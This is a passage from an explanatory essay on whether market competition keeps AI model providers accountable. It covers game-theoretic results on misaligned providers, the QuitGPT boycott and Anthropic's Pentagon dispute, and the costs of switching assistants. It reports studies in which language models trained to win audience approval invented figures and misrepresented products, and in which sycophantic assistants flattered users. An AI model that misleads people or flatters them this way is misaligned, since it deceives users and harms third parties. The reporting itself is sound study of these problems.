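1. All the providers commit at the same time to a conversation rule, which fixes how their assistant will reply to anything the user might say. In practice, this is the step of training and releasing a model.
2. The user sees these rules and decides how to use the assistants.
3. She talks to them, forms a view about the unknown fact and chooses an action.
4. She and all the providers receive their utilities.

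Collina and colleagues study this game's Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. The providers care about what the user does and have no interest in her subscription fee. The only sanction in the model is that a provider loses its influence over the user's decision when it loses her to a rival.

The condition on the providers' aims borrows an idea from geometry. The convex hull of a set of utility functions consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The user's utility must lie in or near the convex hull of the providers' utilities. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ and a constant c such that, for every action and every possible state of the facts,

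|(w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c) − u| ≤ ε

Here u is the user's utility, U₁ to Uₖ are the utilities of the k providers, and ε is the largest remaining gap. The theorem requires only that the weights exist, so nobody has to know them or calculate the average. Adding a provider can't make the condition harder to meet, since its weight can be zero.

### Two drug makers with opposite biases

Suppose a doctor must prescribe either drug A or drug B. Six patients in ten need A and the other four need B. She cannot tell which patient is which, but the assistants can. She gets 1 for the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. The maker of each drug runs an assistant, and each maker gets 1 when the patient receives the right drug plus 2 whenever she prescribes its own. (The paper keeps all utilities between 0 and 1, but the scale makes no difference here.)

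| What happens | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B | Average of the two makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for a patient who needs A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A for a patient who needs B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B for a patient who needs A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B for a patient who needs B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both makers are badly misaligned, since each would rather sell its own drug to a patient who needs the other one. But the average of their utilities is exactly 1 more than the doctor's utility in every row, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

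If only the maker of A offered an assistant, that assistant could recommend A for everybody. The doctor would learn nothing from it, would prescribe A because most patients need it, and would be right 60 per cent of the time. The maker of A would average 2.6 per patient and the maker of B 0.6. Once the maker of B can also offer an assistant, it can offer an honest one, which the doctor will choose. This raises the maker of B's average to 1.8 and lowers the maker of A's to 2.2, which the maker of A cannot prevent.

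No other dishonest arrangement can last either. The two makers' payoffs always add up to twice the doctor's success rate plus 2. The total is 4 if she is always right. Otherwise it is lower, so at least one maker is getting less than it would under honest advice and can gain by offering it. The general proof works the same way. In equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to the rule that is best for the user, so no weighted average of the providers' utilities would rise either. One such average is nearly the same as the user's own utility, so she too would gain little from the switch.

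### Two providers with the same bias

If both assistants earn a commission on drug A, both providers have the utilities in the "Maker of A" column, and every weighted average of their utilities is that same column. The best choice of c then leaves a gap of ε = 1. The guarantee is the best outcome minus 2ε, which is −1. This guarantees nothing, because the doctor cannot get less than 0.

Both assistants now recommend A for everyone, and their providers get 2.6 each. A provider that became honest would win the doctor but get only 2.2, so neither has a reason to change. The doctor can switch between them every day and still be right only 60 per cent of the time. She is in the same position as the customers of Schoppa's three carmakers, who could not get a safe car by changing brands.

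Biases that look opposed can also overlap. If some patients need no drug, the makers of A and B disagree about which drug to sell but both want to sell one. The average of their utilities is then 1 more than the doctor's after any prescription and equal to hers when she prescribes nothing, so the condition no longer holds exactly. AI providers' biases could overlap in a similar way, because those that earn more from heavier use would all like people to rely on assistants more, even though they compete over whose assistant people use.

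### What each version of the theorem assumes

The paper has three main results, and all of them need the convex-hull condition.

In the first, the user consults all the assistants and makes the best possible use of what they tell her. If a perfectly aligned assistant could lead her to the best action given everything she and the providers know, then in every equilibrium she gets at least what that assistant would give her, minus 2ε.

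The second result covers a less calculating user, who reports her beliefs honestly in every round of conversation. She is more likely to choose actions that look better to her, but she doesn't always choose the best-looking one. An aligned assistant only has to give her a good estimate of what each action is worth. But the theorem also requires her information and the providers' information to be substitutes, which roughly means that each matters less to someone who already has the other. She loses 2ε, plus an amount due to her unreliable choices and an estimation error that shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

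With two possible actions, the paper's formula guarantees a 95 per cent probability that the main part of that error is below 0.1 only after about 120 trillion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, so real conversations might get there far sooner, but the theorem does not show that they would.

The third result is the closest to ordinary consumer exit. The user tries all the assistants, then uses only the one that serves her best. She gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, with no extra assumption about information. The drug example works in this version.

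Having several advisers is not enough, because they also have to respond to one another. The paper shows this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two in three defendants are guilty, and the judge's utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, and their utilities add up to the judge's.

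Suppose the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each plan as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor calls everyone guilty, since a judge with no other information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent, because the judge would stop believing him if he included any more. The judge gets an average of 5/3, even though she hears both. If the two take each other into account, she gets the full 2. So a user who compares answers from two assistants is safer if their providers expect her to compare them.

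### Whether real providers have the right mix of aims

Collina and colleagues give two reasons to expect the condition to hold. One is commercial rivalry, as in the drug example. The other is that every provider may be aiming at the user's true utility and missing it at random, in which case the errors would average out.

The second reason depends on there being more providers than the market has. The paper gives a formula for how many are enough if their errors are independent. With ten possible actions, ten possible states of the facts, a gap of ε = 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula gives 415 providers. Fewer might be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case and weights every provider equally, but only a few companies make the leading assistants.

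Independence is also doubtful, because companies that train on much of the same text, with similar methods and commercial pressures, are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Averaging does not remove an error they all share, however many companies there are.

The paper's tests are encouraging but limited. In one, a language model told to judge like an ordinary person stood in for the user and scored 1,000 moral scenarios, while a hundred rewordings of its instructions stood in for the providers. The best weighted combination of the hundred had about 52 per cent less error than the best single rewording. In a similar test that used real people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was more than 70 per cent. An unweighted average of the providers did worse in the film test than the best single provider, so the result depends on finding good weights.

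These stand-in providers were the same model with different instructions, so they are weak evidence about companies with different interests. The tests also measured average error, whereas ε in the theorem is the largest error. A combination can match the user's views on almost every question and still be far off on the one that matters to her.

A test on opinion polls used real people and nine language models. Here too, a combination of models usually matched a person's answers better than any single model did.

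In small simulations of the market, with up to six providers, results met or exceeded the theoretical guarantee, and in most of them adding a second provider brought a significant gain. If that carried over to real markets, even one good rival would help users a lot, but the simulations assumed that users choose perfectly.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly stylized. Equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. The model also assumes that the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears and that providers stick to fixed rules. Fixed rules suit today's AI models but may not suit future ones that change as they interact with people.

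The model assumes the answer most favourable to accountability on each of the four questions. Everyone can leave, they lose nothing by leaving, providers know exactly what would win a user back, and providers' decisions affect nobody else.

### Many users, and why personalization matters

The theorem covers a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things, and finds that the result depends on whether providers can treat users differently. A personalized provider sets a separate conversation rule for each user, as an assistant with memory can. An anonymous provider has one rule for everybody, like a model that anyone can download.

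With multiple users, the condition is that each provider's utility is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility is close to a weighted combination of the providers' parts for her action. Under this condition, every user does well in every equilibrium if providers can personalize their advice, but all users may end up with useless advice if they cannot.

Suppose two savers, Ann and Ben, each choose among twenty funds, one of which is the best. The best fund is worth 1 to a saver, any other fund is worth 0, and leaving the money in the bank is worth 0.1. A random guess is worth 0.05 on average, so without advice both use the bank. The first provider gains 1/3 if Ann finds the best fund and 2/3 if Ben stays with the bank. The second provider gains 1/3 if Ben finds the best fund and 2/3 if Ann stays with the bank.

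Under anonymity, a provider tells both savers the same thing. If the first provider names the best fund, both savers buy it, and the provider gets 1/3. If it says nothing useful, both stay with the bank, and the provider gets 2/3. The second provider has the same choice, so neither says anything useful, and each saver gets 0.1 instead of 1.

With personalization, the first provider can inform Ann but not Ben, which would bring it a total of 1. The second provider informs Ben but not Ann. Both savers then find the right fund, and each provider gets 1/3, less than it had when both were silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older result about prices, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete away their profits.

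Personalization also protects users when someone with unusual preferences joins the market. Existing users keep their guarantee in the personalized game but can lose it in the anonymous one. There, providers serve everyone well only under stronger conditions, for example if each provider's utility is a weighted sum of users' utilities and the provider can reveal all it knows.

On opinion-poll data, errors were about 40 per cent larger under the stronger condition than under the weaker one. Even under the weaker condition, some demographic groups were harder to match than others, as one would expect if the models share some blind spots.

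In practice, a provider usually personalizes by remembering the user, and neither model includes the fact that this stored memory makes it harder for her to leave. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example would lose slightly more than 0.3 by changing assistants. Of every ten patients, four need drug B, and the maker of A can now recommend its own drug for three of them without losing her. The doctor is then right 70 per cent of the time. An honest rival would raise this to 100 per cent, but the gain of 0.3 is smaller than her loss from switching. When switching involves a loss, the guarantee in the version where she picks one assistant is the best outcome minus either 2ε or that loss, whichever is larger.

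The extended theorem also leaves out much of the benefit of a long memory. It compares the user's result with what an aligned provider could achieve using only information that the providers in question all share. If her current assistant has years of conversations that no rival has seen, the theorem does not guarantee her the benefit she could get from them.

Another problem with the personalized game is that each user sees only the rules that apply to her. A journalist who tests a personalized assistant mainly learns how it treats journalists, whereas testing an anonymous model would show how it treats everyone. Users need to discover a common grievance before they can organize, and this privacy would make that harder.

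### What models learn when they compete for approval

The theorem assumes a user who judges assistants by how well her decisions turn out, but real people often have to judge by how a message sounds. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests what happens to language models trained to win contests judged this second way.

The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

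A model wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or article. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters who read both versions, gave their thoughts and picked one. In the simplest form of training, the first model learned to imitate the winning version. In a second form, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

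El and Zou tested the trained models on new material against their untrained versions. A third language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for training with text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement over the untrained model. The harm rows show the share of messages with each kind of harm before and after training.

| Setting | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
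|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Contests won | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| | Misrepresentation of the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| | Figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| | Figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| | Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

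Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the description named no material. Another changed the death toll it reported for a bombing from 78 to 80. In the one exception, Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it was. Disinformation on social media rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts, which is a serious increase. But the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, although the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. The abstract's election figures also mix results from both models.

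The simulated audience is another weakness. Its members were mostly described in a few lines of biography, and the paper's examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced them with demographic profiles, the trained models still won more contests and produced more populism and misrepresentation. But the average change in made-up election figures was zero, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

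In one test, real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same margin as in the simulation. This supports the gain in persuasiveness, at least for sales, but the test did not measure whether buyers would stay loyal to a seller that had misled them. The participants never received the product, so they could not find out that the case was not silicone. El and Zou accept that real users may know better and punish made-up claims. They show that winning and misleading tended to rise together, but not that the misleading messages were the ones that won.

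Their results don't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's user can judge things that the audience could not. The proof depends on the maker of B being able to win the doctor over by being right more often, which it could not do if she chose the assistant that sounded most confident.

A second difference is that the customer for a sales model is the seller, and the trained model served the seller better because it sold more. Providers competing for sellers' business would have a reason to supply such a model, and this could count as success by the theorem's standard, which leaves out the buyers.

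### Do users reward flattery?

Assistants talk to their own users, so the nearest equivalent of a misleading sales pitch is flattery. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with users and validates them when criticism would help them more.

The most direct evidence on choice comes from an experiment with 500 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Each participant had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Participants picked the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The order in which they tried the assistants made no detectable difference.

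People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people also rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than other replies. They had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity, even though its replies could distort their judgment.

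Whether this counts against competition depends on what users want. A user who wants company and reassurance may be getting them, in which case the market is serving her. But if she wants good advice and chooses an assistant by how well it seems to understand her, her choice misleads providers about what she wants. A blunter assistant might serve her better, but its provider can't profit from that if she leaves after the first conversation.

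Flattery is also plausibly a bias that all providers share. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that the human preference data used in this field can favour replies that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. Providers that train on such data will all lean towards agreement, so their errors will not cancel as the two drug makers' did.

Still, 45 per cent of the participants preferred an assistant that did not flatter them, which leaves room for a provider to serve those people. The participants also chose after a few minutes of talk. Users who live with the results for months may choose differently, particularly in work where mistakes show. A programmer whose code fails to run soon finds out that the assistant's praise for it was undeserved. Competition should work best for this kind of task, where users know what they want and can check whether they got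 it.

Competition works less well when flattery harms someone other than the user. In the 2025 experiments, sycophantic replies made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others. If an assistant tells a user she was right in a quarrel with her brother, she may like it more and keep her subscription. Her brother has to deal with the result, though he had no part in choosing the assistant.

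## The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

In Collina, Goel and colleagues' models, users change assistants to get better advice. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT instead asked people to leave ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant, to punish its provider, OpenAI, for its political ties. Less than a month later, OpenAI agreed to supply the US military, and departures jumped. Three days later, OpenAI amended the agreement, which on the surface looks like exit working as its defenders say it should.

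### The campaign before the contract

QuitGPT began in early February on Reddit, Instagram and its own website. Geo News' *‘QuitGPT' explained* (2026) gives the campaign's two main grievances. The first was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each donated $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Donald Trump. The second was that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that deports migrants, was screening résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. On its site, the campaign also objected to planned advertisements in ChatGPT, to OpenAI's lobbying for data centres and to its retreat from its nonprofit mission.

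QuitGPT promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop all donations to Trump, the Republicans and the technology industry's political fund, a condition that did not involve the military.

From the start, the campaign's count of supporters was much larger than the number of people known to have left. In February, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF's *Boykott gegen ChatGPT*, the organizers claimed 700,000 supporters but only about 17,000 registrations on their site. According to a footnote on the site, QuitGPT counted anyone who had shared the campaign on social media or joined online, so someone who reposted the appeal but kept paying for ChatGPT would be counted as a supporter.

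### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement

The military contract, worth up to $200 million, had belonged to Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human oversight.

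Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, describes how the dispute ended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the department's terms. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had earlier supported Anthropic's position, announced OpenAI's own agreement with the department.

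OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main clauses, which allow "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI maintained that the agreement still protected both of Anthropic's limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It relied partly on running the models only in the cloud, behind safety filters it operated, with its own security-cleared staff involved. The contract's wording was weaker than the limits. It barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI argued that such weapons would in any case need a model running on the device, which it was not supplying.

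According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, one official wrote that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had both accepted a compromise that Anthropic was offered and turned down. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a deal, and it told the government that it opposed the designation.

### What happened on 28 February

The most quoted figure of the boycott comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how people use apps. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February, to almost four times the number on Friday. Sensor Tower's post did not give the number of uninstalls, so the figure does not show what share of users left. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls ran at about three times their average for the previous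 month.

Downloads and daily use changed much less. The table shows Sensor Tower's estimates of the changes from the previous day in the United States.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

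Some of the fall in ChatGPT's daily users may be the usual weekend dip, since people use it for work. Its US daily users were down only 2 per cent from the previous week, although visits to its website were down 17 per cent. On Monday its daily users worldwide rose by 3 per cent.

That same Monday, Claude overtook ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had also been climbing for other reasons. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Claude had been in Apple's top ten since Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking the plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Anthropic had just released a tool for importing a user's memory from another assistant.

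Farrant (2026) reported the campaign's own count as 1.5 million people on 2 March, and KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) put it at 2.5 million later that week. The larger figure covers people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost 0.28 per cent of its roughly 900 million weekly users.

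### What the departures could have cost

The loss of revenue depends on how many of those who left were paying. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) calculates that OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month if 10 million people left and 5 per cent of them were subscribers, which implies $20 per subscriber. He compares this with OpenAI's revenue target of about $30 billion for 2026. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI would lose about $2.5 million a month if all of the campaign's 2.5 million people left.

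| People who leave | Share who were paying | Subscriptions lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 5% | 125,000 | $30 million | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 5% | 500,000 | $120 million | 0.4% |
| 2.5 million | 100% | 2.5 million | $600 million | 2% |

(Alberto gives 0.33 per cent for the middle case, but $10 million a month is 0.4 per cent of the target.) The last row is an upper bound because it counts everyone who shared a post as a subscriber who cancelled. The first row is probably too low for the same number of departures, because the campaign targeted paying subscribers.

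In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, an increase of 300 million in a little over six months. At that rate, about one and a half million a day, the service would have replaced 2.5 million lost users in about two days. It might have grown faster without the boycott, and a new free user does not replace the $20 a lost subscriber paid.

### Why OpenAI changed the agreement

On 2 March OpenAI published new contract language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The prohibition covers tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The published additions did not change the clause on weapons.

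The order of events and OpenAI's statements about it are documented, but everything beyond that is inference. OpenAI's stated reason was to make its principles "as clear as possible", given that the Department already shared them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes Altman's post from the same day, which said that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

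Lost revenue is the weakest of the possible causes. The sums were small, and a subscriber who cancelled at the weekend had usually already paid for the month. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI could see how many people were cancelling, and it may have feared that the trend would continue, but no published evidence shows that it did.

Bad publicity is the better explanation, because Altman talked about how the deal looked. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store had risen 775 per cent on the Saturday, and an Associated Press report in the Inquirer describes the company as forced into damage control, which is the reporter's interpretation but a reasonable one.

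There is very little evidence of pressure from employees. Altman planned to gather the staff on 3 March to discuss what to do next, which suggests that they had questions. But the meeting was planned for after the amendment, and a company would probably hold one after such a weekend whether or not its staff had objected.

The Department must also have agreed to the new language, since OpenAI could not rewrite the contract alone. The Department had just broken with one supplier over limits on surveillance and may not have wanted a dispute with the replacement. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the conflict between the Department and the AI companies, and had asked for its terms to be open to all of them.

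The most plausible account is that OpenAI responded to publicity, and that the departures added to it by giving journalists uninstall figures to report. But OpenAI could not have learned from those figures what to change. The amendment closes a specific gap, the purchase of personal data, and someone had to describe that gap, whether a critic, an employee or a lawyer. If users had any effect, it came from exit and voice together.

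QuitGPT's condition was about donations, so the amendment did not meet it. People who had left over surveillance got a concession, but they cannot enforce it because the contract is between OpenAI and the Department. OpenAI's remedy for a violation is to terminate the contract. OpenAI did restate all three of its limits in a set of national security principles in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

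### Somewhere else to go

The organizers thought this boycott could succeed partly because switching assistants is easy. Alberto quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of QuitGPT, who argued that the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023 worked because they were "narrow and easy", with a clear target and plenty of good alternatives. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, repeats the claim that switching takes ten seconds and costs essentially nothing. It adds that a small loss of subscribers might matter because OpenAI was spending about $3 for every $1 it earned and its investors watched subscriber numbers closely.

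ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps had fallen from 69 to 45 per cent in the year before the boycott, so people were clearly able to go elsewhere. One in five users of AI chatbots had more than one installed. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, people who can switch this easily tend to leave without complaining, and the campaign made up for that by giving a public reason for leaving. But the earlier decline also makes the boycott's own effect harder to isolate.

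Sociologist Dana Fisher, quoted by SRF, thinks that boycotts rarely change a company's behaviour unless they reach a critical mass. Alberto tries to estimate that mass from an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which groups of 20 people abandoned an agreed convention once a quarter of them pushed for a different one. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million people. He admits that the experiment concerned social norms in small groups. The threshold is probably too high for a boycott, which can succeed without converting the other customers if it costs the company more than giving way would.

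Other critics doubt that people who leave ChatGPT escape the system they object to. Ciriello, in *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing*, asks what they should use instead, since other AI companies also work with the military. The US military reportedly used Claude in its interventions in Venezuela and Iran. Google's technology has served the Pentagon's drone-targeting programme, Project Maven, and Microsoft supplies cloud computing to military and intelligence agencies. Ciriello grants that the Nestlé boycott changed how companies marketed infant formula, but points out that the food industry stayed just as concentrated. He prefers antitrust enforcement and publicly governed AI to boycotts.

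Ciriello is right about anyone who objects to all military work. Anthropic had never opposed it, and Amodei said the company was still willing to work with the military within its limits. For these users, the leading providers resemble Schoppa's three carmakers, whose cars all have the same defect, though QuitGPT also recommended smaller services such as Lumo and Confer. Users who objected only to a provider accepting "all lawful purposes" had a real alternative in Claude. So exit was useful to people whose complaint happened to match a difference between the companies.

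The campaign was still urging people to leave ChatGPT in June, as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, described it as a youth-led movement. A later article, *Raving Against the Machine*, credits it with getting more than four million people to cancel their subscriptions. That would be about 8 per cent of the roughly 50 million subscribers Alberto reports, but the figure is more likely a later total from the campaign's count of everyone who had taken some action.

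### The government leaves Anthropic

The US government also left an AI provider in the same days. It left Anthropic because the company insisted on too many limits on military use, whereas the protesters objected that an AI company had accepted too few.

The Department had advantages that no group of consumers has. Its contract was worth up to $200 million, as much as 830,000 people would pay in a year at $20 a month. As a single buyer, it did not need to organize anyone, and Anthropic knew exactly which contract term would have kept it as a customer. The Department could also make other customers leave. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts that after Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March, the Department ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the Department. Some contractors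 may drop Claude altogether because they cannot tell what the ban covers.

Anthropic responded by suing, a form of voice that can bind a government. Hegseth had used two statutes, which led to two cases with different outcomes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). She set aside the designation under the first statute. That statute requires an "adversary" who engages in sabotage or subversion, and enforcing a contract in good faith did not qualify.

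The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court nevertheless thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". They also found that the Department had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public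 statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported the government's opposition on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation stays in force, and the California injunction does not affect it.

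Even the federal government has not left Anthropic completely. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the appeals court's ruling does not cover the rest of the government. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for finding security flaws in software, to vetted US public-sector security teams. Even a buyer with a huge budget may find it hard to give up a product it considers better than the alternatives.

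The pressure also did not make Anthropic give in. In Clark and colleagues' terms, the government could credibly leave, but Anthropic did not depend on it enough to give in. Anthropic was gaining consumers as the Pentagon left, and by September the court had noted reports that the company's valuation had passed $900 billion. The effect on other providers may be larger. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former senior officials argued that companies will hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

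### Pressure in proportion to spending

In a market, protesters' influence depends on how much they pay, whereas an election would count each of them equally. More than nine in ten ChatGPT users don't have a subscription, so when one of them leaves, OpenAI loses at most some advertising revenue and a little reach. A subscriber who leaves takes away $240 a year, while a government department can take away $200 million. When the two want opposite things, a provider that prioritises revenue will favour the department.

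A democratic argument for letting the department win is that it answers to an elected government, while Anthropic's executives and ChatGPT's subscribers answer to no electorate. It is not obvious that either group should decide what a country's armed forces may lawfully do. OpenAI leaned this way in its July principles, which describe the role of AI companies as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone".

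But an election gives a government authority to make and carry out laws, and Lin found that the Pentagon had broken the law by using its power as a customer to punish criticism. The D.C. Circuit saw no such punishment in the case before it, so that question is still open. American elections also don't represent everyone the contracts affect. Americans who fear surveillance can at least vote against the government that buys the software, but people in other countries who might face an autonomous weapon cannot, and cancelling a ChatGPT subscription would not protect them.

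## What it costs a user to change assistants

Supporters of the ChatGPT boycott said that switching assistants takes ten seconds. That is fair for someone who opened an account last week, but an assistant used for years has stored a good deal of information about its user. By the logic of Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a long-standing user may have to put up with changes that would drive a newcomer away.

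### What one user leaves behind

Nora, a hypothetical bookkeeper, has used ChatGPT for two years. She uses it to draft letters to clients, repair spreadsheets and plan meals around her father's diabetes. She now wants to switch to Claude or Gemini, but she could lose her saved memories, the provider's inferences about her, her chat history, her connected accounts, her working habits and any attachment she feels to ChatGPT.

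Saved memories are notes that an assistant keeps between conversations, for example that Nora likes short replies. They are the easiest thing to move, but Nora has to move them herself. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives her a prompt to paste into ChatGPT, which replies with a list of what it has stored. She then pastes the list into Claude. Google's import tool works in much the same way, and the technology site Android Authority points out that it has no direct link to other assistants. 9to5Mac notes that the prompt would work in any direction between assistants with memory.

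Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that users can import what matters "in under a minute", but the company's help page calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Nora's spreadsheet conventions will probably transfer, but she may have to tell Claude about her father's diabetes herself.

Inferences are conclusions about Nora that she never stated, such as how much explanation she needs or that she worries about money. Anthropic's prompt also requests "any context you've learned about me from past conversations", so it can capture the conclusions that ChatGPT can put into words, but there may be others that it can't. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, explain that AI systems can keep explicit records, such as logs and profiles, but can also compress many conversations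 into general patterns that aren't stored in any single place. Nora can't easily check the list for gaps, because she has forgotten most of what she typed. Dorri and Zwick argue that this difference in recall gives the provider power over the user, and that it grows with every conversation the provider logs. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure the effect.

Chat history takes longer to move. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, Nora can download her conversations as a searchable ZIP file, which may take up to seven days to arrive. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says Gemini accepts these files up to 5 gigabytes and lets her continue the old chats. Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including to train AI models, although she can delete those chats. Anthropic's import tool accepts only memory, so if she chooses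 Claude, her old chats stay on her computer.

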